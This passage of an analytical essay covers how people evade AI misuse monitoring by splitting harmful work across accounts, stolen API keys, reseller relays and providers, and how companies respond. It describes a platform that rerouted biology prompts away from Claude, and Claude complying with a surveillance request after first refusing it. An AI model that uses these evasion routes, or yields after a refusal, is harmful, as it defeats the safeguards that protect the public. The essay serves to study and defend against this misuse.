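Sun and colleagues describe a theoretical problem with linkage, which is that one person can look like several and several people can look like one. This problem also occurs in practice. Anthropic investigated an account that someone had used to draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and found that it was a reseller's relay through which more than a dozen unrelated customers had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A monitor that combined all the account's messages would have mixed these customers' projects together.

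A French-speaking hacktivist switched among stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a company's model, so that the attacks blended in with the legitimate owners' traffic. Each owner's history then contained only part of the attack, alongside honest work.

New accounts can also be plentiful for anyone with enough money. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. This was not a decomposition attack, since Alibaba was using the accounts to copy Claude's abilities into its own models. But an attacker who splits tasks could buy access from similar suppliers. That access may be getting more expensive, as National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, citing Google, reports that underground prices for compromised AI accounts and developer credentials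 more than doubled in 2026.

Someone can use several accounts without splitting a task. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts that produced social media comments and cartoons. The operators used many accounts for similar work, and no answer supplied a part that another lacked.

Requests that go to another company are even harder to connect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the actors the company disrupted increasingly appeared to use several AI models. The 2026 report of the same title adds that they may use different models at different points in an operation.

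One platform automatically switched to a competitor's more permissive model for biology prompts that Claude would refuse. Its developers also wrote a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude. The platform served dozens of life-science researchers in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days.

### Why nobody can count the attacks

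These records show that people split up harmful work, but not how often they do it. Anthropic says its published cases are not typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Guru and colleagues had a larger sample, but they selected accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques. Accounts used to ask a few ordinary-looking questions would seldom provide that detail.

The distortion could be very large. Suppose that 1,000 careless attackers and 1,000 careful ones use a service, and that the provider catches half of the first group and 1% of the second. Its records will contain 500 careless attackers and 10 careful ones. The careful ones make up half of all attackers but only 2% of the records. (These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real detection rates.)

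The records can also include people who meant no harm. Cisco Talos often could not tell whether a security tester who claimed to have a client's permission really had it or was trying to get past the safeguards. Anthropic says the people in its five biology cases are working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. Increases in recorded misuse are also hard to interpret. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium-risk or higher grew from 33% in the first half of their study year to 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

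### What the companies do when intent is unclear

Companies say they use real cases in training, but they give few details. Anthropic investigated surveillance by Chinese security bodies and found that Claude had correctly refused a request, then complied after further prompting. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic says it is using these findings to develop safeguards and train its models, but it does not describe the training or its effect. Google said in November 2025 that it uses what it learns from misuse to strengthen both its classifiers and its model. Such training could correct the failure in the first Claude case, where Claude could see the evidence. It could correct the second only if individual sessions contained enough evidence to justify a refusal.

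Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document on how the model should behave, recommends handling ambiguous requests by imagining everyone who might plausibly send the message in that context and choosing the response that would be the best policy for all of them. It takes this approach because Claude usually can't verify who is asking. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine to answer even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer could do little harm.

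This is close to the earlier rule that weighs the harm from answering attackers against the benefit to everyone else. The method can use earlier turns, because the group of people who might plausibly send the sensor question is different when the session already contains the battery and motor questions. In a new session, the cheat and the physics pupil get the same answer.

OpenAI's approach puts less weight on who is asking. In August 2025 the company introduced safe completions with GPT-5, replacing training that had mainly taught models either to comply or to refuse. The newer method penalises replies that violate the safety policy, more heavily for serious violations, and otherwise rewards helpfulness. The model can then answer in general terms and leave out dangerous detail without first determining the user's intent.

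Safe completions, like other partial answers, work best when attackers need more detail than honest users do, and they may still supply usable fragments. When every answer is acceptable in full, no single reply contains anything to penalise.

Anthropic also sends some requests to a less capable model. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when a classifier detects a restricted biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5. This still gives honest users some help while giving attackers less than Fable 5 could. The benefit depends on how much less Opus 5 can do. Opus 5 drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application, including its central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The classifiers did not block that work, because the research was dual-use and explicitly aimed at weakening the virus.

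In an earlier case that turned out better, a researcher planning to adapt bird flu viruses to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked such work. Anthropic, which has access to the messages, estimates that the help was mainly clerical. But the company is judging its own safeguards, and its estimate isn't based on a measured comparison with what the researcher could have done alone.

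According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's most capable models block clearly prohibited cyber activity, such as developing ransomware, request by request. They also describe a verification programme that lets defenders keep using the models for riskier work that both attackers and defenders do. The programme is similar to the access scheme that Wybitul proposed.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about biology after two cases in which researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly without interference from its classifier. It argues that a classifier can't allow beneficial uses and prevent harmful ones when nobody can reliably tell what the user intends. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted-user programmes, combined with signals about accounts and institutions and enough stored data to detect misuse.

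Verifying who users are and what they are working on can fail to catch decomposed requests. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and Anthropic notes that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist in such a programme could pass every identity check and describe the work honestly while asking for help with one part of a weapon.
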